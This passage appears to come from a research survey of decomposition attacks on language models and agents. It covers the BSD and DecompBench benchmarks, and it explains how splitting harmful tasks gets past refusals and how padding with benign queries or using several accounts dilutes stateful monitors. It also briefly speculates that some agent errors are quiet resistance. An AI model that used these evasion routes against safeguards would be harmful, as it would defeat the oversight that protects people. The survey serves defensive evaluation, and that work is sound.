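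The attack often failed because the small model asked a simpler question without the context needed to answer it. Some forbidden questions also concerned a single fact, so the small model had nothing to split. Multiple choice makes the attack easier than it would be in practice, because the correct answer is among the options and the attacker only has to recognise it. The WMDP questions are proxies for hazardous knowledge, and experts did not consider their answers explicitly dangerous. High leakage on this test therefore shows that filters can miss the transfer of related knowledge, but not that an attacker could complete a harmful project.

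Glukhov and colleagues varied the attack, the attacking model and the larger model, but they did not include the control used by Jones and colleagues, in which the small model answers its own simpler questions. Working through a problem in steps can improve a model's answer without outside help, so some of the measured leakage may not have come from the larger model.

### The cost of preventing leakage

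Glukhov and colleagues also ask what a defence would have to do to guarantee low leakage. They require the expected leakage to stay below a limit, ε, for any set of questions and any attacker the provider wants to guard against. The 2024 version describes a simple defence that meets this requirement by sometimes returning an empty reply. It gives the real answer with probability

t = min(ε / L, 1)

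where L is the most that one answer could be expected to leak. If L is 0.93, as in the composer example, and the limit is 0.1, the user gets a real answer about 11% of the time. An honest user who sends the same question gets the same treatment, so the defence also destroys 89% of its value to her.

The limit gets harder to meet when the attacker asks several questions in separate sessions. In the simplest case the leakages add up, so six questions with a limit of 0.1 each could leak 0.6. To keep the total at 0.1, the provider would have to answer each question less than 2% of the time. This assumes that the defence has no record of earlier sessions. A provider that can link a user's sessions might do better, because it could answer freely until the combined leakage approached the limit.

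Glukhov and colleagues conclude that any proper defence will "inevitably" make the model less useful. But their more general theorem, which covers every defence that meets the limit, caps a model's usefulness to an honest user only to the extent that what the user wants to know overlaps with the forbidden knowledge. The loss could be large for a microbiology student and zero for someone who wants help with a cover letter.

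They compare the problem to data privacy. Organisations used to publish records with the names removed, until researchers showed that combinations of the remaining details could identify people. Differential privacy, a later method, adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. The comparison helps explain why harmless pieces can add up to something harmful, but it is less encouraging as a guide to defence. Noise can hide one person while leaving the average of thousands nearly intact, whereas the student and the attacker may need exactly the same fact.

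### Would the standard condemn teaching?

By the definition above, a chemistry lesson on how reactions work counts as a leak, because it makes pupils slightly better at answering forbidden questions about chemistry. Glukhov and colleagues open their paper with an illustration in which advice on expressing empathy is among the answers that would help someone plan a scam. A provider that had to block every leak would have to block most education.

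This is a strong objection to zero leakage as a rule for providers, but not to leakage as a measurement, since a tester can record that a set of answers helped an attacker without claiming that the model should have withheld them. Glukhov and colleagues also allow some leakage, through ε, and acknowledge that a defence would harm honest users. But they offer no method for choosing ε, which determines whether the chemistry lesson is acceptable.

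Much of the trouble arises because the formula compares the attacker's belief after talking to the model with his belief before, as though he had no other way to learn. Jones and colleagues cite an argument that testers should instead measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. If a music dictionary would have brought the pupil to 75% anyway, the chatbot's answers raised her only from 75% to 80%, and the leakage falls from 0.93 to about 0.05. By that measure, a model would leak very little by repeating a standard textbook but would still score highly for solving a problem no textbook covers.

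A tester could make this change by letting the attacking model search the web or read a textbook before the first measurement. Glukhov and colleagues allowed neither, so their scores don't distinguish answers available in any library from answers only a strong model could give.

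## Uplift and detection in one benchmark: Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

An attacker who splits up a task needs correct answers and must keep his account until he has collected them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), which is meant to measure both with the same questions. The name refers to stateful monitors, which keep evidence from a user's earlier requests and judge the requests together. The paper first appeared in June 2025, and Brown and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS that year as *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* and revised it in April 2026.

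In the benchmark's threat model, the attacker wins only if he completes the harmful task without the provider detecting him. The provider has to keep the model useful for everyone else, so it can't win by blocking all queries.

### How to calculate uplift

In BSD the weak model, W, splits the task as well as putting the answers together. The misuse uplift from the strong model, S, is

U = P(W + S) − P(W)

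where P(W + S) is the share of tasks the attacker completes with both models, and P(W) is the share he completes with the weak model alone.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of BSD's biology questions correctly by itself. When GPT-5 answered six simpler questions for each original one, the pair got 78% right, an uplift of 10 percentage points. When Gemini 2.5 replaced GPT-5, the pair got 88% right, an uplift of 20 points.

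The result depends heavily on the weak model. Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5, so the uplift was zero. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but it started low partly because of its own refusals, which an attacker could have removed with further training. Some of the 37-point uplift therefore has little to do with GPT-5's abilities.

Uplift measures only the strong model's contribution, so as open models improve, it can fall while total misuse rises. An attacker who runs Qwen3-235B alone gets 73% of the questions right, while one who combines GPT-5 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gets about 51%.

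The formula also leaves out time. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker who already has a copy of the strong model could still benefit from the provider's hardware, which might run it a hundred times faster than his own computer. BSD would record no uplift, because it scores only whether the answers are correct.

### Choosing the questions

Brown and colleagues wanted questions that are too hard for weak models, that models with safeguards refuse, and that a capable model without refusal training can answer. Without the last criterion, a failed attack might only mean that the question was impossible to answer.

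HarmBench was too easy for weak models, and models with safeguards did not refuse the questions in WMDP, which Glukhov and colleagues used to measure leakage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of those questions. Brown and colleagues also searched sets of difficult mathematics problems and standard jailbreak tasks, but found none that were both hard enough and reliably refused.

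They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's biology questions to make them harder and more harmful, then filtered the results.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidate questions | 4,800 |
| Several strong models without refusal training all give the same answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

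An appendix gives a different count, with 7,500 candidates over three rounds and 57 left at the end. The team then removed the seven most similar. By either count, about 99% of the candidates were eliminated.

The benchmark treats an answer as correct when strong models agree on it, which is risky because these models are trained on similar text and can make the same mistake. The last filter increases the risk, because a weak model that gave the right answer to such a question would be marked as failing it, and the question could stay in the benchmark. If the strong models had agreed on a wrong answer to 2% of the 1,227 refused questions, or about 25, and all of those had passed the filter, half of the final 50 questions would have a wrong answer in the key.

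That is an extreme case, and Brown and colleagues have some evidence against it. They ranked ten models by their general performance on biology tests and compared that ranking with the models' scores on BSD. The rank correlation was 0.94 for BSD but only 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. BSD evidently tracks ability much better than WMDP. But strong models wrote the answer key, so other strong models that share their mistakes would also score well.

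The filters also determine some of the results in advance. Qwen2.5-7B scores poorly on BSD partly because the team kept questions it had failed, and a different model of similar ability would probably do better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses almost everything in BSD because the team selected questions it had refused. GPT-5's refusals are more informative because the team did not use GPT-5 to filter questions.

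Anyone can download the code from the project's repository, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, but researchers have to apply for access to the questions. This restriction keeps hazardous material out of circulation and makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also means few outsiders can check the answer key.

### Attack results with twelve queries per task

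In the main experiments, the attacker used Qwen2.5-7B and could send the strong model twelve queries per task. Compared with asking the questions directly, splitting them up raised the share answered correctly from 1.3% to 50.6% with GPT-5 and from 3.0% to 46.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These jumps of more than 40 points greatly overstate the uplift. BSD marks a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses everything scores 0%, while someone who guesses among four options would score about 25%. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it split the questions and answered all the pieces itself. Subtracting those scores leaves an uplift of about 17 to 23 points for GPT-5 and 13 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

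Multiple choice inflates the final scores too. If the attacker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, he scores

k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 50.6% therefore corresponds to knowing about 34% of the answers. BSD grades each question separately, but outside a test he would also need to get many connected steps right.

Brown and colleagues compared two versions of question splitting with four jailbreak methods on six models. One version follows earlier work by Jones, Glukhov and their colleagues. For the other, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B to split questions better. Each method could use at most twelve queries.

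| Strong model | Splitting, earlier version | Splitting, trained version | Best of four jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 46.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 65.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| o3-mini | 82.0% | 81.2% | 86.1% |
| o3 | 52.0% | 68.8% | 56.7% |
| o1-preview | 60.4% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

Ordinary jailbreaks did at least as well as splitting on four of the six models (both Claude models, o3-mini and o1-preview). All four jailbreaks beat both versions of splitting on o3-mini, but that model usually answers the questions when asked directly, so an attacker would not need either approach. The paper describes splitting as the strongest attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its table shows a jailbreak slightly ahead.

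The comparison is biased in both directions. Taking the best of four jailbreaks favours jailbreaking, because one of the four may score highest by luck. But three of the jailbreak methods disguised only the question, and the undisguised answer options may have prompted some refusals. Twelve queries is also a much smaller jailbreak budget than the MHJ testers had.

A more basic problem is that these scores count correct answers even if the provider would have caught the attacker, while under the threat model he must also escape detection. Brown and colleagues test detection in separate experiments. The share of tasks completed without a flag would match their definition of success better, and would probably favour splitting, because they found jailbreaks easier to detect.

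The version trained to split questions beat the earlier version on five of the six models, by almost 17 points on o3. The training used 700 examples of harmless questions that o3-mini had split and took 40 minutes on eight high-end processors. The training did not make Qwen2.5-7B noticeably better at answering the questions without a strong model, so the gain came from asking for more useful pieces. A test whose attacker splits questions poorly could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

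Brown and colleagues also made a set of cybersecurity questions, on which splitting produced a smaller uplift. The models refused fewer of these questions in the first place, so an attacker had less to gain by avoiding refusals. The set has only 15 questions, which is too few for a precise estimate.

### How precise is a score on fifty questions?

Even the biology set is small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its makers might have written. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of the score is

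SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 50% and n at 50, the standard error is about 7 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 64%. For the 15 cybersecurity questions, the standard error would be 13 points.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual confidence interval is unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples.

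The choice of formula hardly matters for a score of 25 out of 50, where the Wilson interval runs from 37% to 63%, but it matters a lot near zero, where BSD's direct-query scores lie. If a model answers none of the 50 questions, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the model were certain to refuse every such question. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

Repeating the test helps only up to a point. Brown and colleagues generally ran each attack five times, which averages out the luck of individual answers but not the luck of which questions are in the set. Miller separates these two sources of error:

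Var(score) = (V + E/K)/n

Here V is the variation in difficulty between questions, E is the average random variation in the answers to a given question, and K is the number of runs. If the questions' success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, five runs would reduce the standard error from 7.1 points to 4.8. More runs could not reduce it below 4.1 points.

The paper gives error margins for its tests with larger open models, some as low as 2 points on scores around 80%. Those margins probably cover only the variation between repeated runs. They could also cover the variation due to the choice of questions only if nearly all 50 questions were about equally hard.

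Comparisons between attacks can be more precise than the individual scores, because the benchmark uses the same questions for every attack. Miller recommends averaging the differences on each question. If two scores each have a standard error of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them also has a standard error of 5 points, instead of 7 if they were uncorrelated. By that rough standard, the 12-point leads for splitting on o3 and for a jailbreak on o1-preview may well be real. The gaps of less than 4 points on GPT-4o and the two Claude models could easily be due to chance.

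These calculations all assume the questions are independent. GPT-4.1 wrote many of BSD's questions within a limited list of topics, so a model that knows one answer may be more likely to know another. Miller found that related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large as the simple formula gives. The effect on BSD is probably smaller, since the team removed the closest matches, but it would still make the real uncertainty larger than these figures.

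### Where the extra correct answers came from

Brown and colleagues ran the control that Glukhov and colleagues had left out. With GPT-4.1 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x22B as the weak one, accuracy rose as the attacker split each question into more pieces. When Mixtral answered the pieces itself, splitting further made no difference, so the improvement came from GPT-4.1's answers.

A second control used WMDP's biology questions, which strong models answer without refusing. Splitting a question and having the weak model combine the answers scored lower than asking the strong model the original question. This makes sense, because the weak model can omit a necessary piece or misunderstand the answers.

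Refusals therefore lower the attacker's score even when he gets around them, though by varying amounts. BSD's answer key consists of answers on which strong models without refusal training agreed unanimously, so those models should score close to 100%. An attacker who splits the questions for GPT-5 gets about half of them right, which suggests that refusals still lower his score considerably.

An easier set of 126 biology questions gave a less reassuring result. Here the strong model was Llama 3.1 8B and the weak one was Qwen2.5-0.5B. Llama scored 40% when asked directly, and splitting raised the score to 84%. A version of Llama without refusals did better than any attack, but it beat splitting by at most 16 points. When the attacker also jailbroke the pieces that Llama had refused, the score rose only to 87%, and Brown and colleagues expect jailbreaks to make the attacker easier to detect.

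The two sets differ in difficulty and in the models used, so comparing them can't establish why refusals hindered the attacker so much more on the harder questions. One possible reason is that hard questions require reasoning that fails when split into pieces.

### Detecting individual queries

For the detection tests, Brown and colleagues counted prompts derived from BSD as harmful and prompts derived from WMDP as benign controls. They applied the same attack to both sets, so a monitor had to distinguish pieces of harmful questions from pieces of benign ones, not just detect that a question had been split.

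"Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses" reports its results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the false-positive rate at every possible alarm threshold. The AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

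| Monitor | AUC, split queries | AUC, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 3, after further training | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Split queries were harder to detect than jailbreaks both before and after training. The monitor trained on 20% of the prompts from the attack it then had to detect, an advantage that a real provider may lack. An attacker with a different splitter might be harder to catch. Some of the improvement might also come from recognising GPT-4.1's writing, because GPT-4.1 wrote the harmful questions but not the benign ones.

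The benign controls, however, are unusually difficult because they all concern biology with possible harmful uses. Most messages to a chatbot have nothing to do with biology, and a monitor could easily rule those out. The trained monitor would therefore probably separate attackers from ordinary users better than its AUC of 0.76 indicates. That figure is a better guide to how well it would separate attackers from biology students and researchers, who would suffer most from false alarms.

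### Monitoring the whole user

Brown and colleagues also tested monitors that judge a user's activity across sessions. They did not give the monitor only the user's most recent queries, because an attacker could defeat that by sending harmless queries until the incriminating ones dropped out of view.

Their monitor instead scores how suspicious each query is on its own and keeps the user's highest-scoring queries in a buffer, however old they are. When a new query arrives, a language model reads it together with the buffer and decides whether the pattern is harmful. If so, the provider blocks the user's further requests.

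The buffer raised the AUC of the trained Llama Guard from 0.76 to 0.79 and that of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Llama 3 70B did worse than the trained Llama Guard on single queries but better with the buffer, so a provider that chose its user-level monitor by single-query performance might choose the wrong one.

Brown and colleagues call stateful monitors "a promising countermeasure", which seems fair for an AUC of 0.86. But in each test, the monitor judged a sample of a user's history only once. The tests didn't measure how many pieces the attacker had collected when the monitor flagged him, although under the threat model the provider must stop him before he finishes.

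### Hiding the pieces among benign queries

An attacker who expects monitoring can mix the pieces of his task with many harmless queries, which compete for the buffer's limited room. Suppose a user sends 400 queries, four of them harmful, and the monitor can keep 30. If the AUC for single queries is 0.76, a benign query outranks a harmful one 24% of the time, so a typical harmful query would rank below about 95 of the 396 benign ones. The most suspicious of the four might still make the top 30, but the monitor would probably discard most of the harmful queries.

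Brown and colleagues used precision, the share of flags that are correct, to measure dilution. They set each monitor's threshold so that it caught 90% of the harmful cases.

| Share of the attacker's queries that are harmful | Precision, one query at a time | Precision, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

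Dilution made the single-query monitor useless. Even when one query in ten was harmful, the monitor's precision was only 15.6% when it caught 90% of the harmful queries, which implies that it flagged more than half of all benign ones. The values in the column the paper labels as the false-positive rate always equal 100% minus the precision, so they give the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of benign queries or users that the monitor flagged.

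The buffer's advantage is harder to interpret. As the attacker adds harmless queries, harmful ones become rarer, which alone lowers the precision of a monitor that classifies queries. The share of users who are attackers stays the same, so this effect doesn't lower the precision of a monitor that classifies users.

The buffer's precision is also suspiciously steady. In the paper's main protocol, a user has between 10 and 400 earlier queries. If one query in 4,000 is harmful, most attackers with so few queries would not have sent a harmful one, and the monitor would have nothing to find. Precision that stays between 13% and 19% under those conditions may mostly reflect how many attackers were in the sample. Even taken at face value, it means more than four in five flags were wrong.

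Brown and colleagues acknowledge that dilution still causes many more false alarms for every monitor they tested. But it also forces the attacker to send more queries. Hiding twelve pieces at a rate of one in 100 takes 1,200 queries, and at one in 4,000 it takes 48,000. A program could write the harmless ones cheaply, but a provider might notice the volume.

### One attacker, one account

All user-level results assume one account per attacker, but using several might take fewer resources than dilution. An attacker could split twelve pieces evenly across four accounts, and a separate buffer for each account would then never hold more than three of them.

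Brown and colleagues reply that creating accounts takes resources, especially if a provider checks identity or payment details, and that switching between accounts can look unusual. They also cite Anthropic's report on a cyber-espionage campaign whose attackers split intrusions into requests that each looked plausible. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by banning accounts.

The espionage case is good evidence that bans can be useful against people who split up tasks, but weaker evidence for a buffer that follows one account. Brown and colleagues admit that Anthropic did not specify how the attackers had distributed their activity between identities. BSD could test such a buffer by dividing each attacker's pieces among two, four or eight accounts and measuring how quickly the AUC falls from 0.86.

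## Agents given one subtask at a time: DecompBench

In the tests described so far, an attacker ends up with text, code or pictures that he still has to use. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as web browsers, databases and command lines, can also act for him. If he splits the deletion of a company's files into subtasks, the agent does the damage by carrying them out, and he has no answers to combine afterwards.

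*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests agents against attackers who split a harmful task into subtasks. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace, and the agent gets each subtask in a fresh session.

### Checking the environment instead of the answer

Tools also let researchers grade an attack by its effects. They can copy an organisation's software onto a test machine, let the agent work there, and check whether files are missing. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) provides an environment like this, with working file storage, code repositories and messaging. For each of its 356 tasks, a script checks the final state of the environment for damage, and GPT-4.1 reads the record of the agent's reasoning and actions to judge whether the agent behaved safely. DecompBench adapts its categories of harm from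 *OpenAgentSafety*.

The two methods often disagree. When o3-mini reached the risky step, the judge called its behaviour unsafe 73% of the time, while the script found damage 32% of the time. The script misses failed attempts and can't detect an abusive message. The judge also misses some damage. Both methods gave Claude Sonnet 4 an unsafe rate of 49%, yet in 15% of tasks the script found damage after a run the judge had called safe.

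Scripts that check the final state of the environment work well for tasks split into subtasks. A judge could easily overlook the harm because the record of each subtask looks harmless, but a script can detect missing files however the attacker worded the requests. The agent's own account is no substitute for this check. In one DecompBench run, GPT-5-mini misread a reply from a simulated employee, passed the wrong value to every later step, and reported success throughout, although the environment contained none of the changes that the task required.

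A script can also give credit for doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. On τ-bench's airline tasks, a program that returned only empty responses scored 38% and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some simulated customers wanted impossible changes to their tickets, and the benchmark counted an empty response to them as correct.

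### A harmful task as a graph

Kothamasu and colleagues wanted each task to be harmful as a whole but to consist of several dependent steps that are individually benign. Each task also had to be too hard for a weak model that does not refuse requests.

DecompBench began with 101 manually written outlines. Each outline is a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow runs from each step to any step that needs its result.

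Suppose a school gives its pupils an agent that can use the school's calendar, database and email, but forbids it to help with parties on school premises. A pupil who wants to hold one has five steps to complete:

1. Find a classroom that is free on Friday afternoon.
2. Look up her classmates' email addresses.
3. Book the classroom.
4. Make a card that gives the room and the time.
5. Email the card to her classmates.

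Arrows run from step 1 to step 3, from step 3 to step 4, and from steps 2 and 4 to step 5. Pupils have many good reasons to book rooms and email each other, and no single step produces a party.

The steps in the outlines are abstract. A program filled them in from a catalogue of 335 actions that the environment allows, so "find a free classroom" could become a database query in one task and a search of a web calendar in another. The program left out some optional steps at random and added a conversion step wherever one action's output did not fit the next action's input. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rejected implausible attacks, and GPT-4o turned each remaining graph into a written request that states only the goal. The researchers checked every task by hand.

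The finished tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, destruction of systems, harassment and financial crime. Most require several services, and about one in ten requires the agent to message a simulated employee. The attacker already controls an agent with access to an organisation's systems, as a dishonest employee might.

Of the benchmark's 253 tasks, 118 fall into two categories, financial crime and tampering with audit records, and these 118 come from at most 22 outlines. Tasks with the same outline will tend to succeed or fail together, so the benchmark provides less information than 253 unrelated tasks would.

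### Splitting the task and scoring the result

The graph can't be used directly as an attack, because a step that is harmless in the graph, such as adding a row to a table, can become plainly harmful when the task specifies a backdated row in an audit log. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o split the written task again, so that no single instruction reveals the purpose. GPT-4o gets the task and a description of the environment, but not the graph, and writes six subtasks on average.

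The agent receives the subtasks in order, and the researchers clear the conversation history after each one. This imitates an attacker who uses a different account for every subtask. Changes to files and databases remain until the researchers reset the environment at the end of the whole task. The pupil's agent would send the invitations without any record of having booked the room, but it would find the finished card in her folder.

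Each task has about four checkpoints, which are changes that a successful attack must produce, such as a new row in a particular table. Fixed rules decide about 75% of the checkpoints. GPT-4o wholly or partly judges the rest, because no rule can decide whether a forged document looks convincing. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample of 150. If task i has cᵢ checkpoints and the agent passes pᵢ of them, then over T tasks

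Full success rate = (number of tasks with pᵢ = cᵢ) / T

Checkpoint pass rate = Σ pᵢ / Σ cᵢ

The full success rate counts only tasks the agent completes in full. An agent that booked the room and made the card but emailed the wrong class would not count toward this rate but would still raise the checkpoint pass rate. Likewise, an attacker who copies a database but doesn't cover his tracks counts as unsuccessful if the task requires both.

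The refusal rate is the share of tasks in which the agent explicitly declines the undivided request or at least one subtask. Any failure without an explicit refusal counts as a capability failure.

### Results for seven agents

| Agent | Refused, undivided | Refused, split | Full success, undivided | Full success, split | Checkpoints passed, undivided | Checkpoints passed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
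| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% | 6.8% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% | 9.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% | 12.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% | 13.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% | 11.0% | 87.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 14.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% | 39.2% | 64.5% |

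Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the undivided tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. Their full success rates rose from at most 2.8% on undivided tasks to between 42.7% and 68.3% on split ones. The exception is Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model that refused fairly few of even the undivided tasks.

Most of the remaining failures were errors rather than refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused more split tasks than any other agent, but refusals account for only 32% of its failures. Misusing a service's commands was the most common error for four of the seven agents. When GPT-5-mini failed through an error, it first went wrong in the last third of the sequence 57% of the time, after it had done much of the job.

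The newest models completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Haiku 4.5's. Extra refusals explain about half of the gap for OpenAI's models and a third of it for Anthropic's. After reading some of the records, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the newer models' failures to overthinking.

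That may be right, but the paper's scoring can't distinguish mistakes from quiet resistance. An agent that carries out a subtask but honestly labels a forged entry would fail a checkpoint without refusing. One of the paper's error types covers cases where the agent took the right action but its wording revealed the harmful intent. In a model as capable as Opus 5, some of these errors may be deliberate.

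Four of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, had one run each. If the 253 tasks were independent, a success rate near 45% would have a standard error of about 3 points, but the shared outlines make the real uncertainty larger. The 5.5-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 could therefore be chance, though the fall in refusals is much too large to be explained that way.

The checkpoint pass rates for undivided tasks look odd. Opus 5 refused all but nine of the 253 tasks (under 4%), yet it passed 13.7% of the checkpoints. Either it often did part of the work before refusing, or some checkpoints pass even when the agent changes nothing in the environment, much as empty responses passed on τ-bench. Running an agent that does nothing would settle the question. Full success rates don't have this problem, because Opus 5 scored zero.

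### Evasion or easier work?

Splitting a task also makes it easier, so the rise in success may not all be harm that refusals had been preventing. The subtasks give the agent a plan, whereas the undivided request states only a goal and leaves the agent to work out how to reach it through several services.

The plan seems to matter a lot. Five of the agents never completed an undivided task in about 205 combined runs where they did not refuse. When the tasks were split, the same agents completed 50% to 73% of those they did not refuse. Qwen3-Coder-30B's success on tasks it did not refuse rose from 21% to 33%. These comparisons are rough, because the few undivided tasks that an agent fails to refuse may be unusually confusing.

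In BSD, splitting questions that models answered without refusing lowered the score, so a plan may help more with long practical jobs than with questions. A direct test would give the agents harmless tasks with the same kinds of graph, such as organising a permitted school event, in both whole and split form. The agents would have nothing to refuse, so any rise in success when the tasks were split would come from the plan.

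Kothamasu and colleagues ran one control, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It attempted every undivided task, completed none, and passed 5.9% of the checkpoints. This confirms that the tasks are too hard for that model. However, an attacker in 2026 can choose from much better open models, and the control did not include the split tasks.

When Jones and colleagues tested combinations of models, they also had each weak model do all the parts by itself. DecompBench lacks that baseline, so nobody can calculate misuse uplift from its results. The uplift might be small, because GLM-5.3, an open model that anyone with enough hardware can run, completed more of the split tasks than either Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with his own copy would have little reason to risk an Anthropic or OpenAI account on these tasks. DecompBench is therefore better evidence of how easily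 agents lose track of a harmful purpose than of how much a given provider's model adds to the danger.

### Are the subtasks really benign?

Kothamasu and colleagues ran three guard models on all 1,522 subtasks to check that each was benign on its own. On average, Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% benign, Granite Guardian 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%.

A small flag rate per subtask adds up over a whole task. If a guard flags 3% of subtasks independently, the probability that it flags at least one of six is

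1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

About one task in six would therefore still contain a flagged part. The true figure is lower if the flagged subtasks cluster in a few tasks, which is likely if some goals are hard to disguise. An attacker who uses a new account for each subtask, as DecompBench assumes, might lose only the flagged account.

The guards' labels are also a weak test of harmlessness. Brown and colleagues found that an earlier version of Llama Guard, as released, was little better than chance at distinguishing pieces of harmful questions from pieces of benign ones. One human annotator agreed with each guard on 95% to 99% of a sample of 150 subtasks, but labeling every subtask benign would also have matched the guards about 97% of the time.

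DecompBench has no benign controls, so it can't show how often these guards would flag an honest employee.

### An attacker who never adapts

GPT-4o writes all the subtasks before the agent starts work, so the attacker can't reword a refused subtask or correct an error, just as in a replay of an MHJ conversation. Since most failures were errors, a person who checked the result of each subtask would probably complete more tasks.

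*Helpful to a Fault* describes STING, a more adaptive attacker for agents. STING plans a harmful task in phases, adapts its follow-up messages to what the agent does, and uses other models to judge which phases are complete. On scenarios from AgentHarm, an existing set of harmful tasks for agents, STING achieved substantially higher task completion than single requests, and it also outperformed multi-turn methods designed for chatbots. The evaluation also measures how long an attack takes to first jailbreak the agent, which matters to providers trying to detect an attack before it succeeds.

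### Tasks divided afterwards: MT-AgentRisk

Researchers can also divide harmful tasks from older benchmarks. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks that use a browser, a command line, a file system, a database or the note-taking service Notion. Most of the tasks were already harmful in earlier benchmarks, including OpenAgentSafety, but the 15 Notion tasks were harmless until the team altered them by hand.

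Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted each task into a conversation of two to seven turns, averaging 3.2. Unlike in DecompBench, the turns belong to one conversation, so the agent can refer back to everything the user has asked. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the agent completed the task, refused it or failed.

Across six models, conversion raised the attack success rate by an average of 16 percentage points. Sonnet 4.5 had the largest rise, from 45% to 72%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest, 8.8 points, but ended with the highest rate, 89%. GPT-5.2 ended at 51% and Gemini 3 Flash at 79%, though the two models scored almost the same on a general index of capability. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training explains the gap.

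The DecompBench judge's verdicts matched those of simple rules on 95% of sampled runs and those of human graders on 94%. But the sample contained only runs that the judge had marked as complete, so the check could find runs wrongly marked as complete but not successful runs that the judge had missed.

Only about 30% of the converted tasks divide the harmful task into parts that look benign. In about 70%, the harmful task stays whole and the extra turns hide it behind another step. On Sonnet 4.5, the divided tasks succeeded 69% of the time and the hidden ones 73%, a difference that could easily be chance.

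Longer conversations also made attacks more successful. In a test of 70 tasks on Sonnet 4.5, success rose when the team split the tasks into more turns, but also when they only inserted unrelated requests between the original turns. Some of the effect may therefore come from distracting the agent rather than hiding the purpose. Conversation length can't explain the DecompBench result, because the agent starts each subtask with an empty history.

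The automatic conversions seem to be reasonably good attacks. When four experienced red-teamers divided 100 harmful tasks by hand, Sonnet 4.5's success rate on them rose from 39% to 93%. On a 100-task sample of the benchmark, automatic conversion raised the rate from 44% to 88%.

### Does building tasks to be divisible make a better test?

Kothamasu and colleagues argue that older tasks often don't divide cleanly. One part may still look harmful, or the conversion may produce a series of requests that no real attacker would send. To compare the two benchmarks, they ran three agents on both. Each cell in the table gives the rate for undivided tasks, followed by the rate for split or converted ones.

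| Agent | Refused, MT-AgentRisk | Refused, DecompBench | Success, MT-AgentRisk | Success, DecompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0% / 24.4% | 88.3% / 5.7% | 32.6% / 48.5% | 0% / 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5% / 19.5% | 90.4% / 6.2% | 31.8% / 44.7% | 0% / 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20.3% / 7.4% | 23.8% / 1.8% | 29.6% / 50.7% | 15.7% / 32.0% |

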